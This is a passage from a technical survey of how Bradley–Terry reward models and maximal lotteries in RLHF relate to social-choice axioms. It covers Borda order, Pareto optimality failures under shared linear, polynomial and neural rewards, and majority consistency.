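The argument so far assumes that the loss has a minimum, but there is none if, for example, everyone ranks the same response first. *Random Utility Theory for Social Choice* (Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia, 2012) gives the general condition, which it credits to Ford. For every way of splitting the responses into two groups, each group must contain a response that beat some member of the other group at least once. If one group never lost to the other, raising all its rewards together would always improve the fit.

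With complete rankings, the condition fails only if every annotator ranks all of one group above all of the other. A single unanimous pair need not make it fail. In the worked example, d never beat a, but d sometimes beat b and b sometimes beat a, and these wins keep the reward gap between a and d finite.

Pareto optimality still holds when the best-fitting rewards are infinite. In that case, the responses fall into blocks, and every annotator ranks each block above the next. The reward gaps between blocks grow without limit in favor of the preferred block, while the rewards within a block settle into Borda order. Ge and colleagues handle such cases by accepting any ranking produced by rewards whose fit is arbitrarily close to the best possible. In practice, the size of the gaps between blocks depends on when training stops.

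Adding a penalty of (λ/2) Σ r(x)² to the loss makes the optimum finite and unique. With only two responses, a and b, and a loss averaged over annotators who all prefer a to b, the fitted reward gap is about 2.1 at λ = 0.1 and about 3.9 at λ = 0.01. The penalty adds λt to f(t), which is still strictly increasing, so with equal counts the rewards still follow the Borda order, but the guaranteed gap shrinks from 4/m to 4/(m + 4λ).

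The penalty also fixes rewards that the data leave undetermined. If no chain of comparisons connects two groups of responses, adding a constant to every reward in one group doesn't change the loss before the penalty is added. The penalty makes the rewards in each group average zero, regardless of which group people prefer. Responses to different prompts usually form unconnected groups, but this is harmless because the policy depends only on reward differences within a prompt.

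### The Borda theorem for RLHF

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, brought this equivalence into the study of RLHF. They prove that a Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by Borda count (their average win share) whatever the "hidden context". Hidden context is anything that affects a label but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator is. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward that can take any value for any response. It holds with the squared penalty, and also without the penalty whenever a finite optimum exists.

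They also show that a response's Borda count is its average percentile in the annotators' own rankings. This also explains why unanimity holds, since if everyone prefers a to b, a has the higher percentile for every annotator and so the higher average. The fit differs from one that maximises average utility because a percentile does not measure how much better one response is than another.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the result in a small simulation where each alternative is a number between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, an alternative's utility equals the number itself. At 0.8 and above, its utility is equally likely to be twice the number or zero. Average utility therefore rises smoothly over the whole range, but at 0.8 the Borda count drops from 0.9 to 0.45. The learned rewards closely followed the Borda count.

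The pairs do not have to be uniformly random. Halpern and colleagues give a version in which both responses in each comparison are drawn independently from one distribution D. The rewards then follow a weighted Borda count, which is a response's probability of beating a random draw from D. If everyone prefers a to b, a's count exceeds b's by at least half the combined probability of a and b under D, so Pareto optimality still holds. This version does not cover a data set that mostly pairs a new model's outputs with an older model's, because the two responses come from different distributions.

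### What holds for arbitrary counts

Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia (2020), in *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, ask which axioms still hold when the number of labels varies freely between pairs. One motivating example is a study in which online workers compared kidney patients, and a Bradley–Terry model fitted to their pooled answers helped set transplant priorities. Their results cover a broad family of models, including Bradley–Terry and the Thurstone–Mosteller model, which uses a normal curve instead of a logistic one.

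Noothigattu and colleagues reject as too strict the obvious requirement that x get at least as high a reward as y whenever x won every comparison between them. Suppose a beat b 100 times, b beat c once and c beat a once. The requirement would force all three rewards to be equal. The Bradley–Terry fit puts a about 4.7 above b, with c halfway between, which seems more sensible even though it ranks c above b and b won their only comparison.

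Their own Pareto condition compares the full records of a and b. It requires r(a) ≥ r(b) if

- n(a, b) > n(b, a), and
- for every other response x, n(a, x) > n(b, x) and n(x, a) < n(x, b).

In words, a beat b more often than b beat a, and a had more wins and fewer defeats than b against every other response. The proof is by contradiction. If the best fit had r(a) < r(b), swapping the two rewards would give the higher one to a, the response with the better record. That would raise the likelihood, so the original fit could not have been the best.

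As stated, the condition does not cover every unanimous pair in a complete profile. In the worked example, a and d each beat c exactly once, so one of the strict inequalities fails. But the swap raises the likelihood even if a and b have equal records against the other responses, as long as a won more of their direct comparisons. The proof therefore extends to all unanimous pairs in complete profiles. For Bradley–Terry, the first-order condition also rules out a tie.

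The condition uses numbers of wins rather than win shares, which matters when some pairs have more labels than others. If a won 9 of 10 comparisons with x and b won 50 of 100 against x, a has the better share but fewer wins, and the theorem does not apply.

Noothigattu and colleagues also prove monotonicity for any comparison counts: adding a label that ranks a above b never lowers a's reward relative to any other response, and never raises b's. The order of other responses can still change. When they fitted the Thurstone–Mosteller model to one of their randomly generated data sets with four alternatives, extra wins of b over c reversed the order of a and d.

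Two other properties fail. The first is pairwise majority consistency, which requires the rewards to rank every pair as the majority does whenever the majorities form a consistent ranking. In their example, a beats b by 3 to 2, a beats c by 3 to 2, and b beats c by 10 to 1. The Bradley–Terry rewards are 0 for a, 0.316 for b and −1.256 for c, so b ranks above a.

The second is separability. If two data sets each lead to a higher reward for a than for c, a fit to the combined data should too. Their counterexample uses two data sets in which a beats c by 6 to 4. In one, c also beats b by 100 to 1, and in the other, b beats a by 100 to 1. Fitted separately, each data set gives a a higher reward than c. Combined, they strongly favor c over b and b over a, so the Bradley–Terry fit gives c a reward about 3.9 higher than a's, although a beat c by 12 to 8.

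Ge and colleagues remark that these negative results depend strongly on unequal numbers of comparisons. For Bradley–Terry this is true of separability. If each data set compares every pair equally often, the win totals of the two simply add up, so a response that leads in both also leads in the combined data. (Noothigattu and colleagues found failures in about 1.5% of simulated pairs of data sets even with equal counts, but for the Thurstone–Mosteller model, which does not follow win totals.)

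Bradley–Terry can violate majority consistency even when every pair is compared equally often. If we give each pair in the example the same weight, a's win shares add up to 1.2 and b's to 1.31, so b still ranks above a. When Noothigattu and colleagues drew random win shares for three alternatives with a consistent majority ranking, Bradley–Terry departed from that ranking in 16.6% of cases. With equal weight on every pair, the Borda order implies a rate of exactly one in six, which is almost the same.

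### When different groups judge different pairs

A maximal lottery can return a dominated response when different people label different pairs, as the previous section showed. In the following constructed example, maximal lotteries and Bradley–Terry both fail on the same labels. Half the annotators rank three responses c, a, b and the other half rank them a, b, c, so everyone prefers a to b. Each group provides 11 honest labels, distributed as follows.

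| Pair | Labels from annotators who rank c, a, b | Labels from annotators who rank a, b, c | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and c | 9 | 1 | c wins 9 to 1 |
| b and c | 1 | 9 | b wins 9 to 1 |
| a and b | 1 | 1 | a wins 2 to 0 |

With r(c) fixed at 0, the Bradley–Terry fit gives r(a) ≈ −0.97 and r(b) ≈ +0.97. These values satisfy the first-order condition for a, which won three comparisons and has 10 · σ(−0.97) + 2 · σ(−1.94) ≈ 3 expected wins under the model. The rewards reverse the unanimous preference for a over b, and the fitted model gives a only a 13% chance of beating b. If the three responses start out equally likely, a policy trained with β = 1 returns b 66% of the time and a 9%.

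The maximal lottery also fails on these labels, because it returns the dominated response b almost a third of the time. The margins are now 1 for a over b, 0.8 for b over c and 0.8 for c over a, which form a cycle. In a three-way cycle, the maximal lottery gives each response a probability proportional to the margin between the other two, so a and b each get 0.8/2.6, or about 0.31, and c gets 1/2.6, or about 0.38.

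It does even worse if we compute margins from raw numbers of labels, as Maura-Rivero and colleagues define them. That choice is harmless with complete rankings, but here the margins become 2, 8 and 8, and the probability of b rises to 0.44.

If both groups had labelled every pair equally often, neither method would have failed. Annotators would have split evenly between a and c and between b and c, so the maximal lotteries would have been exactly the mixtures of a and c. The Bradley–Terry rewards would have been about 0.76 for a, 0 for c and −0.76 for b.

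More labels in the same proportions would not change either failure. A penalty on the rewards would shrink the gap between a and b but leave them in the wrong order. Adding labels only for a and b would help Bradley–Terry. With eight labels, the two rewards are equal, and with more than eight, a has the higher reward. The added labels would not help the maximal lottery, because the margin between a and b is already 1.

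Even if the group that dominates each comparison with c supplied only 60% of that comparison's labels instead of 90%, the maximal lottery would still return b 14% of the time. With two labels comparing a and b, the Bradley–Terry fit would then be exactly at the point where the order reverses.

Giving every pair the same number of labels does not always fix Bradley–Terry either. Suppose a fourth response d is just below c in both rankings, and the same groups dominate the comparisons with d as with c. With equal label counts, a's win shares add up to 1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.2 and b's to 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8, so b gets the higher reward. The guarantees for both methods therefore require that the same population, or representative samples of it, judge every pair.

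Real data sets do not always meet this requirement. Siththaranjan and colleagues study HH-RLHF, a public data set from the AI company Anthropic in which raters judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. If we treat the criteria as two annotators, each labelled a different set of pairs. A response that is better than another on both criteria could in principle still get a lower reward, as response a did above.

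They tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness labels preferred the harmful answer 52% of the time, compared with 4% for one trained only on the harmlessness labels and 25% for one trained on both. The two criteria usually conflict on these prompts, so the figures do not measure violations of unanimity.

### When the same people judge some pairs more often

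Bradley–Terry needs more than a single population, because unequal counts can reverse a unanimous pair even when every win share is exactly right. This takes at least four responses. In another example constructed for illustration, half the annotators rank a, b, d, c and the other half rank d, c, a, b. Everyone prefers a to b and d to c, and annotators split evenly on the other four pairs. Each pair gets labels from both groups in equal numbers, but the totals differ:

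- 100 labels each for c and d, a and c, and b and d
- 2 labels each for a and b, a and d, and b and c

The fitted rewards are about 1.62 for d, 1.51 for b, −1.51 for a and −1.62 for c. Most of a's comparisons are with c and split evenly, so the fit gives a and c similar rewards. The same holds for b and d. Since d beats c 100 times, their rewards are far apart, and the two labels comparing a and b are too few to offset this. The fit therefore puts b about three units above a, although everyone prefers a to b.

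The number of labels per pair doesn't affect the maximal lottery, which uses only the share of annotators on each side. Its margins are correct here, so it returns only a and d. Weighting the labels so that every pair counts equally in the loss would also repair the Bradley–Terry fit, but only because every pair has labels from both groups.

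## Bradley–Terry with a shared reward model: proofs that unanimity can be violated

The guarantee in the previous section depends on separate rewards, but in a shared reward model, raising one reward changes others. Ge and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry fit can then reverse a unanimous preference, even in the simplest shared model, where the reward is a weighted sum of features. In their setting, annotators supply complete rankings and every pair counts equally, so the uneven data that caused the earlier failures cannot explain the reversal.

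### Linear social choice

Ge and colleagues call their setting linear social choice. Each response x is a list of d numbers, its features, such as the outputs of a frozen language model's last layer. The reward is

r(x) = θ·x = θ₁x₁ + … + θ_d x_d,

and fitting it means choosing the d weights in θ. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number leaves the ranking unchanged, so the ranking depends only on the direction of θ. Each annotator also ranks the responses by a weighted sum of this kind, with a direction of their own.

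This assumption favours the reward model because it guarantees that some linear reward satisfies Pareto optimality (PO). Each annotator's own direction orders every unanimous pair correctly, as does any positively weighted sum of the annotators' directions. If the fitted reward violates PO, the cause is how the fitting method selects from the available rewards.

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* argues that the setting is most realistic when the annotators are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. A violation would then mean that the reward model scores one response above another that is both more helpful and less harmful.

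Linear rewards can produce only a small share of all rankings. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* gives the example of three responses with a single feature, whose values are 0, 1 and 2. A positive weight ranks them in one order, a negative weight reverses it, and no weight produces the other four rankings. With two features, linear rewards can produce at most m(m − 1) rankings of m responses, which is 30 of the 720 possible rankings when there are six responses.

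### Where the earlier guarantee stops

With separate rewards, the fit matches every response's win total. A linear reward has only d weights to adjust, so its first-order condition consists of d equations, one for each feature j:

Σ x_j · (observed wins of x − predicted wins of x) = 0, summing over the responses x.

The fitted model can predict too many wins for one response and too few for another, as long as the errors sum to zero when weighted by each feature. The rewards therefore need not follow the Borda order or respect unanimity.

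The errors cannot cancel in this way if there are few enough responses. Suppose m is at most d + 1 and the features are in general position, meaning that no three responses lie on a line, no four on a plane, and so on. *Axiom Satisfiability* shows that a linear reward can then express every ranking. The weights can even produce any rewards, up to a constant added to all of them. The d equations then force every error to be zero, so everything the previous section proved for separate rewards also holds here.

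With two features, this covers three responses that don't lie on a line, but not four responses. *Enforcing Axioms* shows that four are enough for a violation.

### The theorem and its conditions

Ge and colleagues prove their result for a whole family of losses. Let ℓ(t) be the loss from one label, where t is the loser's reward minus the winner's. Bradley–Terry uses ℓ(t) = log(1 + e^t). Their Theorem 3.1 states that fitting a linear reward can violate PO whenever the non-negative loss ℓ satisfies two conditions:

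- ℓ(t) is lower than ℓ(0) for some t, and
- ℓ is either convex and never decreasing, or strictly convex.

The logistic loss meets both conditions, as do the exponential loss e^t and the hinge loss max(0, 1 + t). The first condition excludes losses such as max(0, t), for which setting every weight to zero is optimal. That solution gives all responses the same reward, so it does not rank them.

Giving up convexity, which makes a loss easy to minimise, does not necessarily prevent PO violations. Ge and colleagues also consider a rule that picks the linear reward whose ranking disagrees with the fewest labels. This rule minimises a non-convex loss, which is 1 for each label the reward gets wrong and 0 for the rest, and it can also violate PO.

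### Six responses and two features

The proof starts from three responses, adds a slightly shifted copy of each, and lets the shift ε shrink. For the logistic loss we can use these features:

| Response | Features | Copy | Features of the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 1) | a′ | (2 − ε, 1) |
| b | (1, 1) | b′ | (1 − ε, 1) |
| c | (0, 0) | c′ | (−ε, 2ε) |

Two thirds of the annotators follow the direction (1, 1), which gives the ranking a, a′, b, b′, c′, c. The other third follow the direction (−1, 0), which gives the ranking c′, c, b′, b, a′, a. The groups disagree about 14 of the 15 pairs and agree only in preferring c′ to c.

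Consider first the fit to a, b and c alone. These three responses don't lie on a line, so the linear reward can match the Bradley–Terry fit with separate rewards. The response a wins two thirds of its comparisons with each of b and c, and c loses by the same margins. The symmetry puts b halfway between them. If t is the gap between neighbours, a's win total requires

σ(t) + σ(2t) = 4/3,

so t is about 0.47, and the rewards are 0.94 for a, 0.47 for b and 0 for c. Since a and b differ by 1 in the first feature only, θ₁ must be 0.47. Since b and c differ by 1 in both features, θ₁ + θ₂ must also be 0.47, which leaves θ₂ = 0.

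Now add the copies. As ε shrinks to zero, each copy merges with its original. Every comparison among a, b and c then appears four times, and the comparisons between a response and its own copy contribute only a constant to the loss. The fitted θ therefore tends to the same value, (0.47, 0). The reward of c′ minus that of c is

−εθ₁ + 2εθ₂ ≈ −0.47ε,

so for small ε the fit ranks c above c′, although every annotator prefers c′.

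Solving the first-order condition numerically shows that the reversal begins once ε falls below about 0.07, so the shift doesn't have to be extremely small. At ε = 0.05, the fitted θ is about (0.40, 0.13). The reward gap in the wrong direction never exceeds 0.01 for any ε, so the fitted model always gives c′ nearly a 50% chance of beating c. This example proves that the order can be wrong, but a policy trained on these rewards with β = 1 would return c and c′ almost equally often.

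The second feature's fitted weight is zero, which is odd because one group values it as much as the first feature and the other is indifferent to it. For the first group, the gap between b and c is twice the gap between a and b, and the second feature accounts for the difference. The rankings show only that a is above b and b is above c, so the fit spaces the three evenly, which gives the second feature no weight.

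The published proof contains a slip here. Ge and colleagues place c′ at (−ε, δε) with δ below 1 and give (1, 1) as the direction of the first group. With that direction, c′ has the negative reward (δ − 1)ε, so the first group would rank c′ below c and the pair would not be unanimous. *Axiom Satisfiability* flags the incorrect direction in a footnote and notes that the proof survives a correction. Replacing (1, 1) with (1, 2/δ) yields the intended ranking for any positive δ. For the logistic loss, keeping (1, 1) and setting δ = 2, as in the table, is simpler and works because θ₂ tends to zero for any δ.

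Leaving out a′ and b′ gives an example with four responses. The fitted θ then tends to about (0.36, 0.17), which still ranks c slightly above c′.

### Disagreement as a limit on the weights

*Enforcing Axioms* explains the cause with an even smaller example, which has a single annotator. With numbers filled in, the annotator follows the direction (0.5, 1) and compares three responses:

- u = (1, 0), which the annotator values at 0.5
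- w = (−0.1, 0.1), valued at 0.05
- v = (0, 0), valued at 0

The single annotator ranks u first, w second and v third. Without any limit on θ, the fit can get all three pairs right and push the loss towards zero by making the weights ever larger. If θ must have length at most 1, the best fit is about (1, 0.06), which ranks v above w, the reverse of the annotator's preference.

Under this limit, the fit has to trade some comparisons off against others. The feature vectors of u and v, and those of u and w, are at least seven times as far apart as those of v and w. Turning θ towards the first feature lowers the total loss because it widens the two large reward gaps and reduces only the small one. Pairs that are compared more often also have more influence on the fit, since each label adds a term to the loss. If we raise the limit on the length of θ, the order of v and w becomes correct at about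 4.3. By then the model fits the two comparisons with u almost perfectly, and improving the fit for v and w reduces the loss more.

Disagreement among annotators can impose a similar limit without anyone choosing it. If annotators disagree about x and y, a large reward gap in either direction causes a large loss on one side's labels. When the differences between the responses in disputed pairs span enough directions, θ cannot grow in any direction. In the example with six responses, the 14 disputed pairs almost completely determine θ, and the difference between the responses in the one unanimous pair is too small to change it much.

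This explanation implies that a linear reward is harmless when there is no disagreement. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) studies labels that all come from one linear utility function. If the labels contain no errors, a number of comparisons roughly proportional to the number of features is enough to predict nearly all new comparisons. If the labels are noisy, as under the Bradley–Terry formula, this guarantee fails for some distributions of pairs, because the labels for two responses of almost equal utility are nearly random.

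### More flexible rewards

*Enforcing Axioms* proves that replacing the weighted sum with a polynomial does not remove the problem, however high the degree, as long as the degree is fixed in advance. The result needs only two features and three annotators. It covers losses that are strictly convex, bounded below, and increasing at zero, including the logistic loss.

The construction for degree one, which is an ordinary linear reward, uses four responses:

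- c₀ = (ε, ε)
- c₁ = (0, 0)
- c₂ = (1.52, −2.04)
- c₃ = (1.88, −2.75)

Two annotators rank by the first feature and one by the second. All three prefer c₀ to c₁ because c₀ has more of both features, but the two groups disagree about every other pair. As ε shrinks, the fitted reward approaches roughly −x₁ − x₂. This reward decreases as either feature increases, although no annotator wants less of either, so it ranks c₁ above c₀ and violates unanimity.

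For a polynomial of degree k, the proof uses k(k + 1) + 2 responses and proceeds in four steps.

1. Treat c₀ and c₁ as a single point and find the best separate rewards for all the responses.
2. Place the other responses so that the simple reward −x₁ − x₂ gives each of them exactly its best value. They lie on k parallel lines, with k + 1 responses on each.
3. Show that no other polynomial of degree k or less does equally well. The difference between two such polynomials would be zero at k + 1 points on each line, and so on all of each line. A polynomial of degree k that is zero on k parallel lines is a multiple of the product of their equations. This one must also be zero at c₁, which lies on none of the lines, so it is zero everywhere.
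4. Move c₀ slightly away from c₁, to (ε, ε). By continuity, the best polynomial stays close to −x₁ − x₂, so it gives c₀ the lower reward.

For each polynomial degree, the theorem gives a set of responses on which the fitted reward model violates unanimity. No finite data set works for every degree. A quadratic can give the four responses above any rewards, so it reproduces the separate Bradley–Terry rewards and ranks c₀ above c₁. For quadratics, the theorem uses eight different responses. For degree ten, it uses 112 responses, while the polynomial has 65 coefficients that affect reward gaps.

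To succeed on the four responses, the quadratic has to rise by at least 1 between two almost identical points, because the minimum gap for a unanimous pair, 4/m, is 1 here. A penalty on large coefficients or early stopping could prevent this rise.

The second extension concerns small neural networks. A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and replaces negative results with zero. A network with one hidden layer of h such units produces a reward surface made of flat pieces that meet along at most h straight creases. *Enforcing Axioms* proves that for every width h of at least 2 there is a finite bound W, depending on h, such that PO can fail for networks whose parameters all lie between −W and W. The bound has to be large enough to allow the reward that the proof constructs.

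That reward has h parallel creases, and between them it falls at different rates as the sum of the two features grows. The proof puts enough responses on each flat piece that any network that fits equally well must have at least three of them on one of its own flat pieces. Three points that are not on a line determine a plane, so the competing network must have the same slopes there. The proof then shows that it must agree with the constructed reward around the unanimous pair, where the reward falls as the features rise. As before, separating the pair slightly makes the reward rank it against the unanimous preference. The number of responses grows with the cube of the width, from 27 for two hidden units to 1,683 for ten, although a network with ten units has only 41 parameters.

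As with polynomials, the model is fixed before the data set is chosen. For any finite set of responses with distinct features, a wide enough network can assign each response's reward separately, and PO then holds if all pairs have equal counts. The theorem shows that no single width is enough for all data sets. *Enforcing Axioms* conjectures, but does not prove, that similar results hold for deeper networks and for transformers of a fixed architecture.

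### Large reward models and many prompts

These constructions place responses carefully to make the reward model fail, and nobody chooses real training data that way. A large reward model also has billions of parameters and learns its features during training, whereas most of the proofs above assume fixed features. But comparing the model's size with the number of responses to a single prompt is misleading, because the same parameters also have to fit every other prompt.

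A reward that is linear in d frozen features has d weights. Labels compare responses to the same prompt, so a prompt with m responses has m − 1 independent reward gaps. The weights can set all the gaps freely only if there are at most d of them across all prompts, which means at most d prompts when each has two responses. A language model's last layer typically has a few thousand features, and preference data sets often cover many more prompts than that.

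A constructed example shows how disagreement about some prompts can reverse a unanimous preference about another. As in the example with six responses, two thirds of the annotators follow (1, 1) and one third follow (−1, 0). Each prompt has two responses, and every annotator labels every pair.

| Number of prompts | Difference between the two responses | Share preferring the first |
|---|---|---|
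| 100 | (1, 0) | 2/3 |
| 100 | (1, 1) | 2/3 |
| 1 | (−1, 2) | 1 |

The fitted θ is about (0.61, 0.13). On the last prompt, the model gives the response that everyone prefers only a 41% chance of winning, because the pair has too little weight in the total loss. The preferred response's reward is 0.35 lower than the other's, a far larger error than in the example with six responses, and the two responses are not near-copies of each other. More labels in the same proportions would leave θ unchanged.

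This kind of failure requires a unanimous pair whose features vary in an unusual way and a model that cannot treat that pair separately from the rest. The set of responses does not have to be cleverly chosen. The proofs do not establish how often this occurs in trained reward models, which is an empirical question. They suggest that more even comparison data could help, and *Enforcing Axioms* proves that it does for linear rewards under idealised conditions.

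Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, look at what happens as the features become richer. They call the map from responses to features an embedding, and they allow any function of the features as the reward. Two responses with identical features must then receive identical rewards. Let P(x, y) be the true win share, and let P_φ(x, y) be its average over all pairs that the embedding cannot tell apart from x and y. The loss in excess of a perfect prediction of every win share splits into two parts:

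average KL(P ‖ P_φ) + average KL(P_φ ‖ σ(r(x) − r(y))).

The first part, the embedding loss, is the loss from merging responses. The second, the agreement cost, measures how far the remaining win shares are from any that a Bradley–Terry reward can produce. Dong and colleagues prove that richer features never increase the embedding loss but raise a lower bound on the agreement cost, because finer distinctions can reveal majority cycles.

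Their simplest example has three responses in a cycle, each beating the next two thirds of the time. An embedding that separates all three has no embedding loss, but the best reward function scores them equally, so the agreement cost is about 0.057 per pair. An embedding that merges two of them averages every win share to one half, so it has no agreement cost, but its embedding loss is also about 0.057 per pair. Separating all three responses therefore doesn't reduce the total loss.

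Dong and colleagues also report experiments with synthetic preferences, joke ratings, sushi rankings and human judgments of chatbot answers, in which the total was often lowest for an embedding of intermediate size. If each larger embedding keeps all the distinctions of the smaller one, it can reproduce every reward the smaller one allowed, so the lowest possible total cannot rise. Any increase then has to come from imperfect fitting or from limits on the rewards, so these results are not evidence that richer features make the best available fit worse.

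The two parts affect unanimity differently. An embedding that merges a unanimous pair gives both responses the same reward, which violates PO, but richer features can fix this. A high agreement cost is compatible with PO, because a Bradley–Terry model with a separate reward for each response cannot fit cycles either, yet it respects unanimity when all pairs have equal counts. Richer features therefore bring the shared model closer to one with separate rewards, where this guarantee holds, at least for the responses that annotators compared. Responses that nobody compared still get their rewards from the shared parameters.

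Training may not find suitable features on its own. Dong and colleagues study a procedure that alternates between fitting the embedding and reward and shifting the data towards responses with high rewards. They prove that neither the error from merging responses nor the frequency of cycles has to fall from one round to the next. They also prove that the procedure settles only when all the responses still in the data have the same reward. This second result is less relevant to standard RLHF because their update has no KL penalty pulling the policy back to its starting point, so any remaining difference in reward keeps shifting the data.

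### An uneven comparison with maximal lotteries

Given complete rankings and no restrictions, Bradley–Terry and maximal lotteries each satisfy their own version of unanimity. The theorems in this section restrict the reward model to a limited class, while the efficiency theorem for maximal lotteries assumes exact margins and no restrictions. Because their assumptions differ, these theorems together do not show that maximal lotteries respect unanimity where Bradley–Terry does not.

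The example with 201 prompts shows what happens when we apply the same restriction to both methods. With exact margins, the maximal lottery for the last prompt returns the unanimous favourite with probability 1, and separate Bradley–Terry rewards also put it first. If we instead estimate the margins with a preference model that predicts a win for x over y with probability σ(θ·(x − y)), we have the same model and loss as the linear Bradley–Terry reward, so the unanimous favourite again gets a 41% chance of winning. The estimated margin is about −0.17, so the maximal lottery always returns the response that everyone likes less. A policy trained on the Bradley–Terry reward with β = 1 and equal starting probabilities would return that response 59% of the time.

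The preference models of Nash learning need not take this form, but they also use one fixed set of parameters for every pair and prompt. Shared parameters in the policy can also break the guarantee. If a policy cannot distinguish a dominated response from the one that dominates it, it returns both equally often, even when the margins are exact.

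## Bradley–Terry and majority preferences

When every response has its own reward and the same annotators compare every pair equally often, a Bradley–Terry fit respects unanimity. Even then, it can rank one response first when most annotators prefer another. A maximal lottery never does this. Researchers disagree about whether this behaviour of Bradley–Terry is a defect or a reasonable way to settle a conflict.

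### Four conditions

Voting theory has several ways of saying that a rule should follow the majority, and a related condition about third options:

- **Majority consistency:** if more than half of the annotators rank the same response first, the rule puts it first.
- **Condorcet consistency:** if a Condorcet winner exists, the rule puts it first.
- **Pairwise majority consistency (PMC):** if one ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the reward model can express it, the rule returns that ranking.
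- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA):** the collective order of x and y depends only on how each annotator orders x and y, and not on where they place other responses.

A response that most annotators rank first beats every other response, so a Condorcet-consistent rule is also majority consistent. PMC applies less often because it concerns the whole ranking. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) notes that, without exact ties, a Condorcet winner exists whenever majority preferences contain no cycle, but one can also exist when the other responses form a cycle. In that case, PMC requires nothing, while Condorcet consistency still requires the rule to rank the winner first.

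Maura-Rivero and colleagues define a majority as at least half of the annotators. Two responses can then each have a majority, and no rule can put both first, so the definition needs to require more than half.

### An example with three colours

Maura-Rivero and colleagues ask five annotators to rank red (R), green (G) and blue (B). Two rank them R, G, B and three rank them B, R, G. Each entry below is the number of annotators who prefer the row's colour to the column's.

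| | R | G | B | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | – | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| G | 0 | – | 2 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 3 | – | 6 |

Three of the five annotators rank B first, so B is the Condorcet winner. The Bradley–Terry fit ranks by total wins and puts R first. With G's reward fixed at 0, the rewards are about 1.55 for R and 1.24 for B. The model therefore predicts that R beats B 58% of the time, although only 40% of annotators prefer R to B. The pairwise majorities give the ranking B, R, G, so Bradley–Terry violates majority consistency, Condorcet consistency and PMC on this one profile.

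Unanimity still holds, because all five annotators prefer R to G and R gets the higher reward. A rule can therefore be Pareto optimal and still contradict the majority preference.

The maximal lottery returns B with probability 1. A policy trained on the Bradley–Terry reward returns R almost every time if the KL penalty is negligible, and Maura-Rivero and colleagues reproduced this result with a small language model. With β = 1 and equal starting probabilities, the policy returns R 51% of the time, B 38% and G 11%.

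Much larger majorities can lose in the same way. Suppose there are m responses, a share s of annotators rank B first and R second, and everyone else ranks R first and B last. R gets the higher reward whenever s is below 1 − 1/m. With ten responses, B can lose even when almost 90% of annotators rank it first. However, the fit never ranks a Condorcet winner last, because a Condorcet winner has a win share above one half against every rival, while the average win share over all responses is exactly one half.

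### The influence of other responses

If we remove G and fit the rewards again, B beats R by three votes to two, so its reward is higher by log(3/2), or about 0.41. Removing G, which everyone ranks below R, reverses the order of R and B even though no annotator has changed their mind about those two, so Bradley–Terry violates IIA.

By itself, this is weak evidence against Bradley–Terry, because by Arrow's theorem every ranking method without a dictator violates either unanimity or IIA when there are three or more responses. The collective comparison behind maximal lotteries satisfies IIA, but the probabilities a maximal lottery assigns to two responses can depend on whether a third is available. In the first worked example, the lottery returns a, b and c equally often, but if we remove c, it always returns a.

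Maximal lotteries do satisfy a weaker condition. If we remove a response to which the lottery gives no probability, the lottery remains maximal, because its expected margin against every remaining response is still at least zero. Bradley–Terry violates even this condition, since an unpenalised policy would never return G, yet removing G changes the result.

Some papers claim that RLHF satisfies IIA, but they use the name for a different property from Arrow's. As Maura-Rivero and colleagues explain, this property comes from the psychologist Duncan Luce and requires the ratio of two choice probabilities to stay the same when the set of options changes. Bradley–Terry has this property once the rewards are fixed, because the odds between R and B depend only on their rewards. It fails Arrow's condition because adding G to the data changes those rewards.

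Dependence on third responses matters more for language models than for elections, because the competing responses come from a sampler. If both responses in each comparison are drawn independently from one distribution, R gets a higher reward than B in the colour example exactly when G makes up more than a fifth of the draws. Two laboratories with identical annotators could therefore train their models towards different colours because their samplers produce G at different rates. The maximal lottery would return B in both cases if the margins are accurate.

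The extra response, G, could also be a paraphrase of R, since it sits directly below R in all five rankings, as a slightly worse version of the same answer would. Adding more such paraphrases lets R rank first even when a larger majority prefers B. If 90% of annotators prefer B to R and all its paraphrases, nine paraphrases that everyone finds slightly worse than R are enough to put R first. If annotators instead choose at random when comparing these versions with each other, B stays ahead.

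Halpern and colleagues point out that near-copies are common in sampled text. They describe a correction by Procaccia and colleagues that gives less weight to responses in crowded regions. With this correction, adding a near-copy barely changes the rewards, but the rewards depend on the chosen measure of similarity. Exact copies don't affect maximal lotteries, but Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can, however close they are. For example, if annotators prefer a paraphrase of a Condorcet winner to the original by even the smallest margin, and the paraphrase also beats every other response, the lottery gives the paraphrase all the probability. This may not matter to users if the two versions say the same thing.

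### The case for the Borda order

Every annotator ranks R first or second, while two of the five rank B last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda order as favouring broadly accepted responses over those with narrower majority support and strong opposition. Critics reply that this rewards blandness. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) adds that the Borda order can give too little weight to a majority with intense preferences.

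The economist Eric Maskin offers a more precise defence in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (2025). He argues that IIA is too strict because it prevents a rule from using evidence about how strongly people feel. In his example, which has the same structure as the colours, 45% of voters rank x, z, y and 55% rank y, x, z. Borda ranks x first. If the first group instead ranks x, y, z, Borda ranks y first, although no voter has changed their order of x and y. Maskin considers this change reasonable, because a voter who places z between x and y probably sees a larger gap between them.

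The inference assumes exchangeability: an outside observer treats each voter's utilities for the three options as draws from an unknown distribution and has no reason to treat any option differently. When a voter ranks z between x and y, the gap between x and y runs from the highest of the three utilities to the lowest. Otherwise it covers only part of that range, so the expected gap is larger when z is in between.

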